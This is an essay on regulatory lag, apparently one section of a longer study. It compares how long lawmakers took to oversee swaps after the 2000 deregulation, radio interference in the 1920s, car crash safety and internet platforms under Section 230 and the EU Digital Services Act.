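In September 1998, Long-Term Capital Management came close to defaulting on derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion. The hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions) had less than $5 billion of capital, according to *Foreword* (Born, 2011). The New York Fed feared for the whole financial system and organized a rescue by 14 of the firms on the other side of the fund's contracts. A few weeks later, Congress passed a moratorium on new CFTC regulation of swaps.

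Focusing events do not always lead to regulation. The fund's near-failure did not strengthen Born's position, probably because the rescue worked. The rescuers used their own money, so there were no ruined savers to testify at a hearing. Richard Lugar, the chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee, later recalled that he and his House counterpart had asked the President's Working Group for advice after both the fund's near-collapse and the concept release. The Working Group consisted of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, three of whom had already opposed Born.

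The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) unanimously recommended excluding most financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the futures law. William Rainer, who had by then replaced Born, signed the report. The group argued that legal uncertainty discouraged innovation, drove business abroad and added to risk in the financial system. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* gives the further reason that financial contracts, such as those on interest rates, are harder to manipulate than contracts on physical goods such as copper, where a trader can buy up most of the stock in a warehouse.

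The Working Group supported some oversight. It wanted to legalize clearinghouses for swaps and put them under a regulator, because clearinghouses would reduce the risk of one failure spreading. It also warned that new regulation might be needed later. Lockwood's *From bombs to boons* traces the policy partly to a change in how people saw derivatives, which they had viewed as a source of danger and came to view as a useful way of managing it.

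Congress broadly followed the advice. President Clinton signed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act on 21 December 2000, according to the CFTC's own history. The Act took most private swaps out of the commission's jurisdiction and overrode state laws against gambling and "bucket shops," businesses that took bets on prices without trading anything. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that it also barred state insurance regulators from regulating credit default swaps, although these resembled insurance.

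### AIG and the Dodd-Frank Act

The insurance company American International Group (AIG) sold credit default swaps on $79 billion of risky mortgage securities. It set aside no reserves because its managers believed they would never have to pay. When the securities lost value, the buyers demanded collateral that AIG could not supply. The government rescued the company in September 2008 and eventually committed more than $180 billion, by Born's account.

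President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. It required swap dealers to register, standard swaps to go through clearinghouses, and many of those to trade on open platforms. For swaps outside a clearinghouse, it called for margin, collateral that each party posts in case it can't pay later. The Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress* adds that all swaps had to be reported to central databases. The Act gave the SEC authority over swaps on a single company's debt or shares, and the CFTC authority over most others.

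Congress gave the agencies 360 days to write most of the rules. They took much longer to bring the main ones into force:

| Requirement | Began to bind firms | Time after the statute |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC swap dealers register | December 2012 | 2 years 5 months |
| Standard swaps between large firms go through a clearinghouse | March 2013 | 2 years 8 months |
| Some standard swaps trade on a regulated platform | February 2014 | 3 years 7 months |
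| Largest dealers post margin on other swaps | September 2016 | 6 years 2 months |
| SEC swap dealers register | November 2021 | 11 years 4 months |
| Last group of firms posts initial margin | September 2022 | 12 years 2 months |

Splitting the work between two agencies caused part of the delay. They had to agree on a definition of "swap" before anyone could know which rules applied, and they did so only in 2012. The margin rules also depended on other countries, because a strict American rule could have sent the business to London, as officials had feared in 1998. Regulators therefore negotiated an international standard and phased it in by firm size. They postponed the last stages by a year during the pandemic.

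The courts also delayed one rule. In September 2012 a federal judge threw out the CFTC's new limits on the size of speculative positions, two weeks before firms had to comply. The commission did not adopt a final replacement until October 2020.

Some loosening began before the rules were complete. In December 2014 Congress repealed most of a section that would have made banks move many of their swaps into separate companies. In 2025 the CFTC moved to drop a requirement that dealers tell customers a swap's mid-market value before trading, which was minor compared with the requirements to clear and report swaps.

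### The four dates, with a second clock

The capability date is 1981, although the first few swaps could hardly have hurt outsiders. An alternative start date, based on evidence of harm, could be 1994, when Orange County, California, went bankrupt after losses on investments that included derivatives. The trigger is the rescue of AIG.

The founding date is the passage of Dodd-Frank, the first national statute to put swaps under dedicated oversight. The 1992 law mentioned swaps only to let the CFTC exempt them. The commission's fraud powers in the 1990s count as partial cover from an older law, though the Bankers Trust order shows that they worked. The effective date is December 2012, when dealers registered under the new rules. Because Congress removed the earlier powers in 2000, a second lag runs from that year.

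| Date or interval | From the first swaps | From the 2000 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1981 | December 2000 |
| Trigger date | September 2008, AIG | September 2008, AIG |
| Founding date | July 2010, Dodd-Frank | July 2010, Dodd-Frank |
| Effective date | December 2012, dealers register | December 2012, dealers register |
| Start to founding | 29 years | 10 years |
| Trigger to founding | 22 months | 22 months |
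| Founding to effective | 2 years | 2 years |
| Start to effective | 31 years | 12 years |

At least the last 12 of the 29 years were the result of a decision, not slowness, because a regulator had noticed the market by 1989 and proposed to reconsider its rules in 1998. The two years to an effective date understate how long full oversight took, since a regulator that has registered dealers but cannot yet make them post margin has only part of its power.

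### Whether the 2000 Act caused the crisis

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 Act "a key turning point" on the way to the crisis. Born, a member of the commission, explains that the majority reached this view because investors bought risky mortgage securities more readily when they could insure them with credit default swaps. Dealers also used the swaps to create bets on mortgage securities, and these bets multiplied the losses when house prices fell. Goldman Sachs alone created and sold more than $70 billion of them.

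Stout (2011) goes further in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis*, tracing the crisis "first and foremost" to the Act. In an earlier article, *Regulate OTC Derivatives by Deregulating Them* (2009), Stout asks whether courts should treat derivatives as unenforceable gambling contracts. This approach would not need an agency, because speculators who cannot collect in court have less reason to bet.

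Four members of the commission disagreed with the majority. Wallison's *Dissenting Statement* (2011) blames federal housing policy for filling the system with bad mortgages. He argues that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of credit default swaps, and that the commission found no sign that Lehman's defaults on its derivatives caused large losses at other firms. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, the other three dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, point out that large banks also failed in European countries, many of which had stricter regulation. An American statute can't easily explain those failures. The three do accept that ineffective regulation and supervision contributed to AIG's failure.

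Pickel (2005), who led the derivatives dealers' trade association, had also defended the Act before the crisis, telling a Senate committee that the legal certainty it provided may have helped firms cope with the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001.

The evidence from Lehman is less reassuring than Wallison suggests. City Journal's *Deriving the Truth*, replying to a similar argument, points out that firms settled their contracts on the failed banks only after the government had seen how much damage Lehman's bankruptcy was doing. By then the government had rescued AIG, so the settlements don't show how the market would have managed alone. Secrecy could also do harm without any default. The Congressional Research Service notes that secrecy seems to have increased fears about hidden losses and made banks less willing to lend.

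The market was already growing very fast before the Act passed, and the figures give no sign that the Act sped it up. Growth after the Act is nonetheless a common argument against it. The trade group's survey that the CFTC cited in 1998 shows that the main types grew 154 percent in the two and a half years to mid-1997, or about 45 percent a year. Born reports that notional value grew more than sevenfold, or about 30 percent a year, in the seven and a half years to June 2008, when it reached $672.6 trillion. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover different contracts.

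It is also unclear what would have happened without the Act. The 1993 exemption already let AIG sell swaps without reserves, and Born's successor did not want to tighten it. AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, could have questioned the company more closely. The commission's majority itself rejected the view that regulators lacked the power to protect the financial system. AIG also ran short of cash in a separate securities-lending business that involved its regulated life insurers.

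The Act probably did little to create the bad mortgages, but it made AIG's failure more likely. It ruled out both new CFTC conditions on swaps and state insurance rules that might have required reserves, though neither was certain to have been adopted in time.

### Deregulation before other crises

*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), an International Monetary Fund study, finds a similar sequence in ten famous financial booms and busts since 1720. During the booms, governments loosened rules, supervised less strictly and often subsidized credit. After the busts, voters usually replaced the government, and the new one tightened the rules. Some of those rules did not last through the next boom. In 1720, Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which banned joint-stock companies formed without its approval. It repealed the Act in 1825, after heavy lobbying at the height of that year's bubble. A crash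 later that year led to more reform.

Dagher read the histories of each episode rather than running a statistical test, and he chose episodes that ended badly, so his study cannot show how often deregulation is not followed by a crisis. He says Sweden's banking crisis of the 1990s fits the pattern least, and wonders whether stronger institutions there are the reason.

Mahmood (2024), in *The Long and Short of U.S. Bank Regulations*, covers calm years as well as crises. He classified 50 American banking laws from 1927 to 2018 as regulatory or deregulatory, then counted articles in six newspapers that mentioned each law within five years of its passage. The index for a year is

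Bank Regulation Index = ln((R + 1) ÷ (D + 1))

where R is the number of articles mentioning regulatory laws and D the number mentioning deregulatory ones. A year with 99 articles of the first kind and 9 of the second scores ln(100 ÷ 10), or about 2.3. Reversing the counts gives −2.3, and equal counts give zero.

Mahmood finds in annual data that a rise in the index predicts fewer bank failures over the following decade, and a fall predicts more. The index helps forecast crises even after accounting for credit growth, a standard warning sign. Loosened rules on lending are the best predictor. Romano's tests cover only the laws that follow a crisis.

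Mahmood reports that three waves of deregulation each preceded a crisis by five to ten years. The 2008 crisis fits that range only loosely, because the laws he lists in the wave before it date from 1994, 1999 and 2005, which is 13, eight and two years before the trouble began in 2007. He does not list the 2000 derivatives Act, so his index is only indirect evidence about swaps. The most recent wave fits better. Dagher wrote in January 2018 that the United States was probably about to deregulate. Congress loosened bank rules that May, and several banks failed five years later, in 2023. But Mahmood's century of data contains only four banking crises, too few to show how long loose rules usually last before a crisis.

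## Who bears the harm: radio and car safety

Congress created a regulator for radio seven years after regular broadcasting began, and one for car design 58 years after Ford put the Model T on sale. Car regulation took longer even though the harm was far greater. Interference between radio stations disrupted people's evening listening, while car crashes had killed about 1.5 million Americans by 1966.

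The length of a regulatory lag may depend on who suffers the harm and who or what they blame for it. Radio interference hurt station owners, who had money and a trade association and blamed a gap in the law. Car crashes killed people a few at a time in thousands of places, and the victims' families mostly blamed a driver.

### Broadcasting under a law for telegraphs

On 2 November 1920 the Pittsburgh station KDKA broadcast the results of the presidential election. Its owner, Westinghouse, wanted to sell the radio equipment it made. According to American Heritage's *Radio Gets Policeman*, the number of receiving sets then rose from under 50,000 to over 600,000 in about a year. Hazlett (1990) recounts in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* that the country had 576 stations by the end of 1922.

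Two stations on the same frequency drown each other out, and two on slightly different frequencies produce a whistle. If one transmits at 990 kilocycles (thousands of cycles per second) and the other at 992, the listener hears a steady tone of 2,000 cycles per second. Broadcasters therefore needed either frequencies at least 10 kilocycles apart or transmitters far enough apart.

Congress had written the only federal radio law in 1912, for radio telegraphy. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* explains that the law made it a crime to transmit without a license from the secretary of commerce, but gave the secretary too little power to reject applicants. Secretary Herbert Hoover rejected some anyway, to prevent interference. In February 1923 an appeals court ruled in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* that he had to license anyone who met the statute's requirements,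 though he could still choose the station's wavelength and hours.

Hoover then spread the stations over about 70 channels. When those filled up, he again stopped granting licenses, in defiance of the ruling. Newcomers had to buy an existing station, and his department would transfer the license to the buyer. The *Chicago Tribune* bought a station in 1924 for $50,000. The Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free license instead, and in January 1926 the department told it that no frequency was left.

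Hoover had wanted a new law from the start. In 1922 he called a conference, mostly of officials, engineers and academics, which resolved that radio was a public utility and that the federal government should control it (Radio Service Bulletin, *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony*, 1922). Hoover said this was one of the few cases where the country was "unanimous in its desire for more regulation" (Radio Broadcast, 1922).

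By November 1925 broadcasters were also asking for regulation, as some AI companies would a century later. Hoover told that year's conference that 578 stations were sharing 89 wavelengths and more than 175 applicants were waiting, according to the Department of Commerce's *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (1926). The new National Association of Broadcasters wanted Congress to base licensing on public need, with "due consideration" for existing stations.

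But Congress still did not act. Members had introduced dozens of radio bills since 1921, and three had passed one house but not the other. Hoover recalled committee members asking why they should bother when the voluntary system was working well.

### Ten months without rules

The system depended on stations obeying limits that Hoover had no clear power to set. Zenith, a radio manufacturer, was licensed to broadcast for two hours on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric's Denver station was not using the wavelength, according to *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*, a set of case notes from Bethel University. Zenith broke those terms in December 1925 and readily admitted it. In April 1926 a federal court in Illinois ruled that Hoover had no authority to impose them.

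Hoover did not appeal. He asked the Justice Department for its opinion, and on 8 July the acting attorney general, William Donovan, agreed with the court. From then on, any licensed station could choose its own frequency, power and hours. Time's *Radio* reports that more than 200 new stations started up in less than a year and that listeners protested angrily. The Federal Radio Commission (1927) later told Congress that it had inherited 732 stations. Of these, 129 were broadcasting between the regular channels, where each spoiled the channels above and below as well as its own frequency. Forty-one used or overlapped wavelengths reserved for Canada.

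Hazlett suspects that Hoover let this happen so that Congress would have to act. The suspicion is reasonable, because Hoover could have appealed or tried to organize a voluntary truce, but his inaction is only indirect evidence of a plan.

President Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927. It created a five-member Federal Radio Commission, which could assign stations their frequencies, power and hours. The commission was to grant licenses of up to three years according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity."

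### A commission with a one-year mandate

Caldwell (1930), the Federal Radio Commission's former general counsel, recalled in *Three Years of Federal Radio Commission* that Congress put the commission in charge of licensing for only one year from its first meeting. After that, the Commerce Department was to take over most of the work. Congress also gave the commission no money. Hoover lent the commissioners a suite of rooms. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission*, they did their own clerical work and borrowed engineers from other agencies, and two of the five died within the first year.

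The commission still worked quickly. It first met on 15 March 1927 and held four days of public hearings two weeks later. It removed the American stations from the Canadian channels. In late April it issued temporary permits only for the regular channels, which forced the 129 stations between channels to move within days. New licenses took effect on 15 June and set every station's frequency, power limit and hours.

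Congress kept extending the commission's mandate and made it permanent in December 1929. The Federal Radio Commission (1930) told Congress that its temporary status had made it harder to hire staff and plan ahead. By then it had a budget of $295,440 and was handling 8,543 applications a year. The Supreme Court declined to hear the commission's first case in 1930 because the statute had given the appeals court an administrative rather than judicial role. Congress amended the statute within months, and the Court upheld the amended version in 1933.

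### Did radio need a regulator?

In 1943 the Supreme Court treated the interference of 1926 as proof that radio needed regulation. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the spectrum could not accommodate everyone who wanted to use it, and compared radio regulation to traffic control for cars.

The economist Ronald Coase attacked this reasoning in 1959. As Moss and Fein (2003) summarize his argument in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, nearly everything of value is scarce, including land. If one person grows wheat on a field while another parks cars on it, both lose. The usual remedy is to let somebody own the field and sell it to whoever will pay most. Congress could have done the same with frequencies, and Coase believed it hadn't because it misunderstood the problem. The government first auctioned frequencies in July 1994, and *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett,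 Porter and Smith, 2010) traces that auction back to his proposal.

Hazlett accepts Coase's economics but disputes his history. People were already buying and selling frequencies before 1926, and regulators and senators knew it. In September 1926 a Chicago station moved to a frequency next to that of WGN, the *Tribune*'s station, and WGN sued. In November a county judge ruled for WGN in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, reasoning that WGN had spent considerable money building an audience on its frequency and that the earlier user had the better right. He ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away, the same separation that the federal commission chose for big cities the next year.

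In Hazlett's view, Congress acted to stop judges from creating such rights. Members wanted influence over who broadcast, and established stations wanted protection from new competitors. The commission satisfied both by giving stations free frequencies but rationing them. Hazlett cites an estimate that free television licenses were worth about $858 million a year in 1975, in 1985 dollars. A 2024 article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes a version of the same argument, calling the commission a device for turning broadcasters into a cartel.

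The best evidence for this view is the refusal to create more channels. The 1925 conference voted down an extension of the band that would have increased the available frequencies by about half. In April 1927 the commission also refused to widen the band, at the industry's urging. Hoover's practical objection was that most receivers could not tune to the extra frequencies and that amateurs were already using them. But listeners could have kept hearing the old stations without buying a new set.

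The *Oak Leaves* part of the argument is weaker. Twight, in *What congressmen knew and when they knew it*, objects that it gets the order of events in Congress wrong. Hazlett's own evidence partly supports this objection, because at hearings in early 1926, months before the ruling, senators were already protesting the sale of wavelengths. A county judge's decision also could not bind stations in other states or clear the Canadian channels. Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, calls the superiority of property rights in that decade a myth.

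Moss and Fein agree that Congress knowingly rejected property rights, but think it did so because it feared that a few owners would control political speech. Representative Luther Johnson warned in 1926 that American politics would be "largely at the mercy of those who operate these stations." If a trust bought every newspaper, he argued, someone could start another, but nobody could start another station once the channels were full. The Act also barred foreigners from holding licenses and limited foreign shareholding in the companies that held them. These restrictions are hard to explain as a favor to broadcasters, since they reduced the number of potential buyers for their stations.

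In a sequel, Hazlett (2014) points out that Congress re-enacted the 1927 law in 1934, after seeing how it worked, and concludes that Congress had intended the results. But members who feared monopoly might also have re-enacted it, since the alternative was to let stations own their frequencies outright. As with the railroads, proof that an industry wanted a law does not show why Congress passed it. For measuring the lag, the broadcasters' support matters more than Congress's motive, because it means they were not fighting to delay the law.

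### Blaming the driver

Fewer than a thousand Americans died in car accidents in 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T. By the early 1920s more than 13,000 a year did. Official figures allow two very different descriptions of what followed:

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles driven |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,300 | 24.1 |
| 1937 | 37,800 | 14.0 |
| 1950 | 33,200 | 7.2 |
| 1960 | 36,400 | 5.1 |
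| 1966 | 50,900 | 5.5 |
| 1972 | 54,600 | 4.3 |
| 2019 | 36,400 | 1.1 |

Annual traffic deaths nearly quadrupled between 1921 and 1966, but Americans drove about 17 times as far, so deaths per mile fell sharply. Carmakers could cite the falling rate as evidence that roads, drivers and cars were improving without federal rules. That argument became somewhat weaker after 1960, when the rate began to rise.

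At first many people blamed cars for accidents. In 1923 more than 42,000 residents of Cincinnati signed a petition to require every car to have a device limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. Motoring groups elsewhere promoted the word "jaywalker" for people who crossed the street in the wrong place, which put part of the blame on the victims.

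Hoover dealt with cars as well as radio. In December 1924 he called a national conference on street safety, which led to a model traffic code for the states on how people should drive and walk. For the next thirty years, safety campaigns concentrated on careful driving, police enforcement and better roads. Carmakers supported this approach, which required little of them.

### The second collision

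Hugh DeHaven, an engineer who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot in 1917, spent much of his later life asking why some people live through violent impacts. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. Most had landed on something that gave way, which spread the force over a longer distance.

The physics applies equally to cars. A body that slows evenly from speed v to rest over a distance d undergoes a deceleration of

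a = v² ÷ 2d

Suppose a car hits a wall at 30 miles an hour and its front crumples by two feet. A driver wearing a seat belt slows down with the car, at about 15 times the force of gravity, which a healthy adult can usually survive. A driver without a belt keeps moving at 30 miles an hour until he hits the steering column. If he stops there in two inches, he decelerates at about 180 times the force of gravity and will probably die. Researchers called this impact with the inside of the car the second collision.

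In the 1950s DeHaven's group at Cornell University collected police and medical reports on car crashes. They found that people died from hitting rigid steering columns and hard dashboards, or from being thrown out when a door flew open. Manufacturers could change these parts regardless of who caused the crash. In 1956 Ford advertised padded dashboards and optional seat belts but lost ground to Chevrolet, and much of the industry concluded that safety did not sell.

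Congress moved slowly. A House subcommittee began hearings on traffic safety in 1956. In the early 1960s Congress passed narrow laws on brake fluid, seat belts and cars bought by the government.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought the research to a wide audience in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published on 30 November 1965. The book argued that manufacturers knew how to make crashes survivable and chose not to. Its first chapter accused General Motors of selling a car, the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension could make it go out of control. General Motors hired detectives to look into Nader's private life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologize to a Senate subcommittee on television. The scandal gave the public a company to blame. (Government tests in 1972 found that the Corvair handled no worse than similar cars, so blame can move a legislature without being accurate.)

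President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966, after both houses passed it without a vote against. The Act required the government to set safety standards for all new vehicles and manufacturers to tell owners about defects. The first standards, which took effect on 1 January 1968, required seat belts, steering columns that gave way in a crash, and doors that stayed shut. Many of these standards copied rules already in use for government cars, which helps explain why the industry complied so soon.

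The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by taking more risks, so total deaths did not fall. Some drivers may well do so, but the direct protection is large. The government estimates that a lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45 percent.

### Airbags, and the retreat to recalls

Most Americans did not wear seat belts, so the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looked for passive restraints, devices that protect people without any action on their part. These included airbags and belts that closed automatically. The agency first proposed a rule in 1969, and airbags became mandatory in all new cars 28 years later.

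| Year | What happened to the passive-restraint rule |
|---|---|
| 1972 | A court sends it back because the agency has not defined its test dummy precisely enough |
| 1974 | Congress bans a related rule on seat belts |
| 1976 | The transportation secretary chooses a voluntary trial instead |
| 1977 | A new secretary orders passive restraints, starting with 1982 models |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration cancels the order |
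| 1983 | The Supreme Court overturns the cancellation |
| 1984 | A third secretary orders a phase-in, starting with 1987 models |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags in all new cars from September 1997 |

The rule that Congress banned in 1974 had led manufacturers to fit an ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their belts. Drivers hated it. The interlock annoyed millions of people every day, they knew exactly whom to blame, and Congress acted against the regulator within about a year.

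In 1983 the Supreme Court found that the agency had given no good reason for dropping the whole requirement. The agency worried mainly that people would unhook the automatic belts, but it had not explained why it could not require airbags instead. Carmakers did have some reason to be cautious about airbags. Early models inflated so forcefully that they killed more than 200 people, many of them children, in crashes the victims would otherwise have survived.

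Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's book *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) argues that such defeats led the agency to largely give up ambitious rules in favor of recalls. A manufacturer could challenge a rule in court before it took effect, and judges wanted proof that a technology not yet in use would work. In a recall case, the agency only had to show that a part was failing in cars already on the road. Judges were familiar with that kind of case, and the agency usually won. In 1974 Congress made recalls more popular by requiring manufacturers to do the repairs for free.

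Mashaw and Harfst found little evidence that recalls prevented many deaths. A rule on steering columns protects the driver of every new car, while a recall fixes a fault only in certain models, and only if owners bring the car in. Few crashes result from such faults. The retreat to recalls also revived the older view that each accident has a particular culprit. DeHaven's research had shown that a car could work exactly as its makers intended and still kill people who might have survived.

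### The four dates for both cases

| Date or interval | Radio interference | Car design |
|---|---|---|
| Capability date | November 1920, KDKA | 1908, Model T |
| Trigger date | April 1926, *Zenith* | November 1965, Nader's book |
| Founding date | February 1927 | September 1966 |
| Effective date | June 1927, new licenses | January 1968, first standards |
| Capability to founding | 7 years | 58 years |
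| Trigger to founding | 10 months | 9 months |
| Founding to effective | 4 months | 16 months |
| Capability to effective | 7 years | 60 years |

Under a stricter reading, radio's lag ends with the Supreme Court's 1933 ruling and totals 13 years. The 1912 law does not count as the founding date because Congress did not write it for broadcasting. However, it gave Hoover a licensing office and some authority, and most stations obeyed him for several years.

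For cars, one could argue that the count should start in 1942, when DeHaven published his study, because nobody could have regulated crash protection before anyone understood it. That gives 24 years to the founding date. Someone concerned mainly with airbags could also put the effective date at 1997, but the 1968 standards already bound every manufacturer.

Congress took about as long to act on radio as on car safety once a triggering event had occurred. Almost all of the difference in total delay came from the wait for that event.

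### How much blame explains

Early traffic law fits poorly with the idea that scattered victims wait longest for regulation. Connecticut set a statewide speed limit for cars in 1901, and Massachusetts and Missouri required driver's licenses in 1903, five years before the Model T. The victims were as scattered then as they would be in 1960, but these laws regulated drivers, whom the public blamed. The dates therefore fit the idea that legislators regulate whoever the public blames better than the idea that regulation depends on how well organized the victims are. They also mean that the 58 years measure a gap in the regulation of car design, since states already regulated driving.

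Blame also depends partly on what companies do. The Cincinnati petition shows that thousands of people were ready to regulate the car itself in 1923, and the industry spent money to change their minds. If companies can influence whom the public blames, then part of the apparent effect of blame is an effect of lobbying.

Other differences between the two cases would have led to radio being regulated sooner anyway. Radio signals cross state lines, and a federal court held in 1931 that all radio communication was interstate, while roads and drivers were traditionally the states' business. Interference was obvious to anyone with a receiver, but it took decades of research to show that a dashboard could kill. Blaming an industry is also not enough by itself to bring quick regulation. Farmers had blamed the railroads since at least the 1870s, but Congress didn't act until 1887. Nor is a request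 from the industry enough, since Congress gave broadcasters a law only after the system had collapsed.

A comparison within radio avoids most of these problems, because the industry, the statute and the technology stay the same. The commission dealt with interference, which hurt the established stations, within four months of its founding. National networks' control of programs hurt independent stations and listeners but benefited the largest broadcasters. The 1927 Act let the commission make special rules for networks, but the commission rescinded its orders on them in the year ending June 1930. According to the Federal Judicial Center, more than half of the country's commercial stations belonged to three networks by the end of 1938. The commission's successor did not restrict the networks' contracts until 1941, 14 years after the Act, and the networks fought the rules in court until 1943.

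## Immunity as a deliberate choice: internet platforms

In 1996 Congress passed a law, now known as Section 230, that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The European Union gave websites a weaker version of this protection in 2000. The EU did not put platforms under a regulator until 2022, and the United States still had no general platform regulator at the end of 2026. Lawmakers had looked at the new business and decided to hold off on regulating it, as with derivatives in 2000, so it is debatable whether the years that followed count as a regulatory lag.

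### Two libel cases and Section 230

CompuServe, an early online service, ran forums without reading what appeared on them. In 1991 a federal court ruled in *Cubby v. CompuServe* that the company was not liable for an alleged libel in one of those forums. According to the free-speech group FIRE, the court compared CompuServe to a newsstand or library, which isn't liable for a libel it doesn't know about.

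Its competitor Prodigy did check its message boards. In 1994 an anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud on one of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* recounts that Prodigy screened messages with software and had "Board Leaders" who removed those that broke its guidelines. Because of this editorial control, a New York court treated Prodigy in 1995 as the publisher of the message. (The brokerage's founders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

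Together, the two rulings made moderation risky. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (2022) points out that a service that removed some posts could become liable for all the others. If a board received 10,000 posts a day and deleted 50 obscene ones, it could be sued over a libel among the 9,950 that nobody had checked.

Congress was then debating Senator James Exon's bill to ban showing indecent material to minors online. According to the digital-rights group EFF, Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden responded to the Prodigy ruling with an amendment that became Section 230. The Supreme Court struck down the bill's indecency bans in 1997, but Section 230 survived.

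Section 230's main clause forbids courts to treat a website as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else wrote. A second clause protects websites that remove material in good faith. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) notes that courts have used the main clause to dismiss claims of negligence and housing discrimination as well as libel. The law does not protect websites from federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, as the Congressional Research Service's *How Broad A Shield?* explains.

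The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 made the protection conditional. A host was not liable for a user's illegal post until it knew about it, but then had to remove the post quickly. Governments could not require hosts to monitor everything. The rules differ most once the victim of a libel has complained:

| Rule | Before a complaint | After a complaint the host ignores |
|---|---|---|
| *Cubby*, 1991, host does not moderate | Not liable | Probably liable |
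| *Stratton Oakmont*, 1995, host moderates | Liable | Liable |
| Section 230, 1996 | Not liable | Not liable |
| e-Commerce Directive, 2000 | Not liable | Can be liable |

The European rule gives victims a remedy, but it also encourages hosts to delete lawful posts, because removing a post takes less work than checking whether a complaint is justified.

### From hosting posts to ranking them

Early message boards mostly showed posts in order of time or topic. Later platforms chose which posts each user would see, and in 2009 Facebook made ranking by popularity the default for its feed. A ranking system typically predicts how a user will react to each post and adds up the predictions. A simple version might be:

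score = P(like) + 10 × P(comment)

Suppose a ranking system counts a comment as ten likes. A user has a 20 percent chance of liking a holiday photo and a 1 percent chance of commenting on it, so the photo scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A false accusation against a local doctor has a 5 percent chance of a like and an 8 percent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85. The system puts the accusation first, although the user is less likely to like it.

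The user who wrote the accusation is still responsible for it. But by deciding that a comment was worth ten likes, the platform helped the accusation reach people who would never have looked for it.

### Whether the wait was a lag

There is strong evidence that Congress chose forbearance toward hosting, meaning that it considered the activity and decided to leave it alone. In Techdirt's *section 230*, a collection of posts on the law, Mike Masnick cites the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff as saying that the negotiators who merged the House and Senate bills added a sentence barring lawsuits under conflicting state laws. According to a Congressional Research Service paper quoted by The IT Law Wiki, platforms have "largely operated without outside regulation," partly because of the law's immunity. Congress revisited the law in 2018, removing some of the protection for sites that facilitate prostitution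 or sex trafficking and leaving the rest in place.

But Congress could hardly have decided in 1996 how to treat feeds that did not yet exist. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) argues that the immunity should cover ranking too. That view has a good practical basis, since any site with more posts than fit on a screen has to put them in some order. Even so, a law can cover a practice its drafters never considered, and such coverage is not evidence of a deliberate choice.

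The delay in overseeing hosting was therefore mostly deliberate, at least until the late 2010s, while the delay in overseeing ranking is better described as a lag. The distinction made little difference to people whom platforms harmed, but it matters for forecasting, because how long a legislature chooses to wait is weak evidence of how fast it can act.

### The turn to oversight in Europe

Germany moved first, with its Network Enforcement Act of 2017. Social networks with more than two million users in the country had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within seven days. The law still dealt with individual posts, but it fined companies up to €50 million for handling complaints badly rather than for a single mistake.

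The British government's *Online Harms* white paper of April 2019 proposed a broader duty of care, owed by platforms to their users and enforced by a regulator. Parliament took four and a half years, under four prime ministers, to turn this into the Online Safety Act of October 2023. The communications regulator, Ofcom, began enforcing the main duties in stages during 2025.

The EU was faster. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2020, and it entered into force in November 2022 and applied in full from February 2024. The DSA kept the conditional immunity for hosts that the EU had adopted in 2000 and added supervision, so a legislature can both protect hosts and oversee them.

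The strictest DSA rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. These companies must assess the risks created by their design and algorithms, reduce those risks and pay for independent audits (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). They must also offer users a feed that is not based on profiling. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines, so the chatbot came under a platform law as well as the EU's AI Act.

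### First fines and court challenges

The Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter. It later fined the marketplace Temu €200 million. In July 2026 it fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. That was its largest DSA penalty so far, according to Stan (2026) in *AliExpress fine*. The Commission has also made a preliminary finding that Meta breached the DSA over scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

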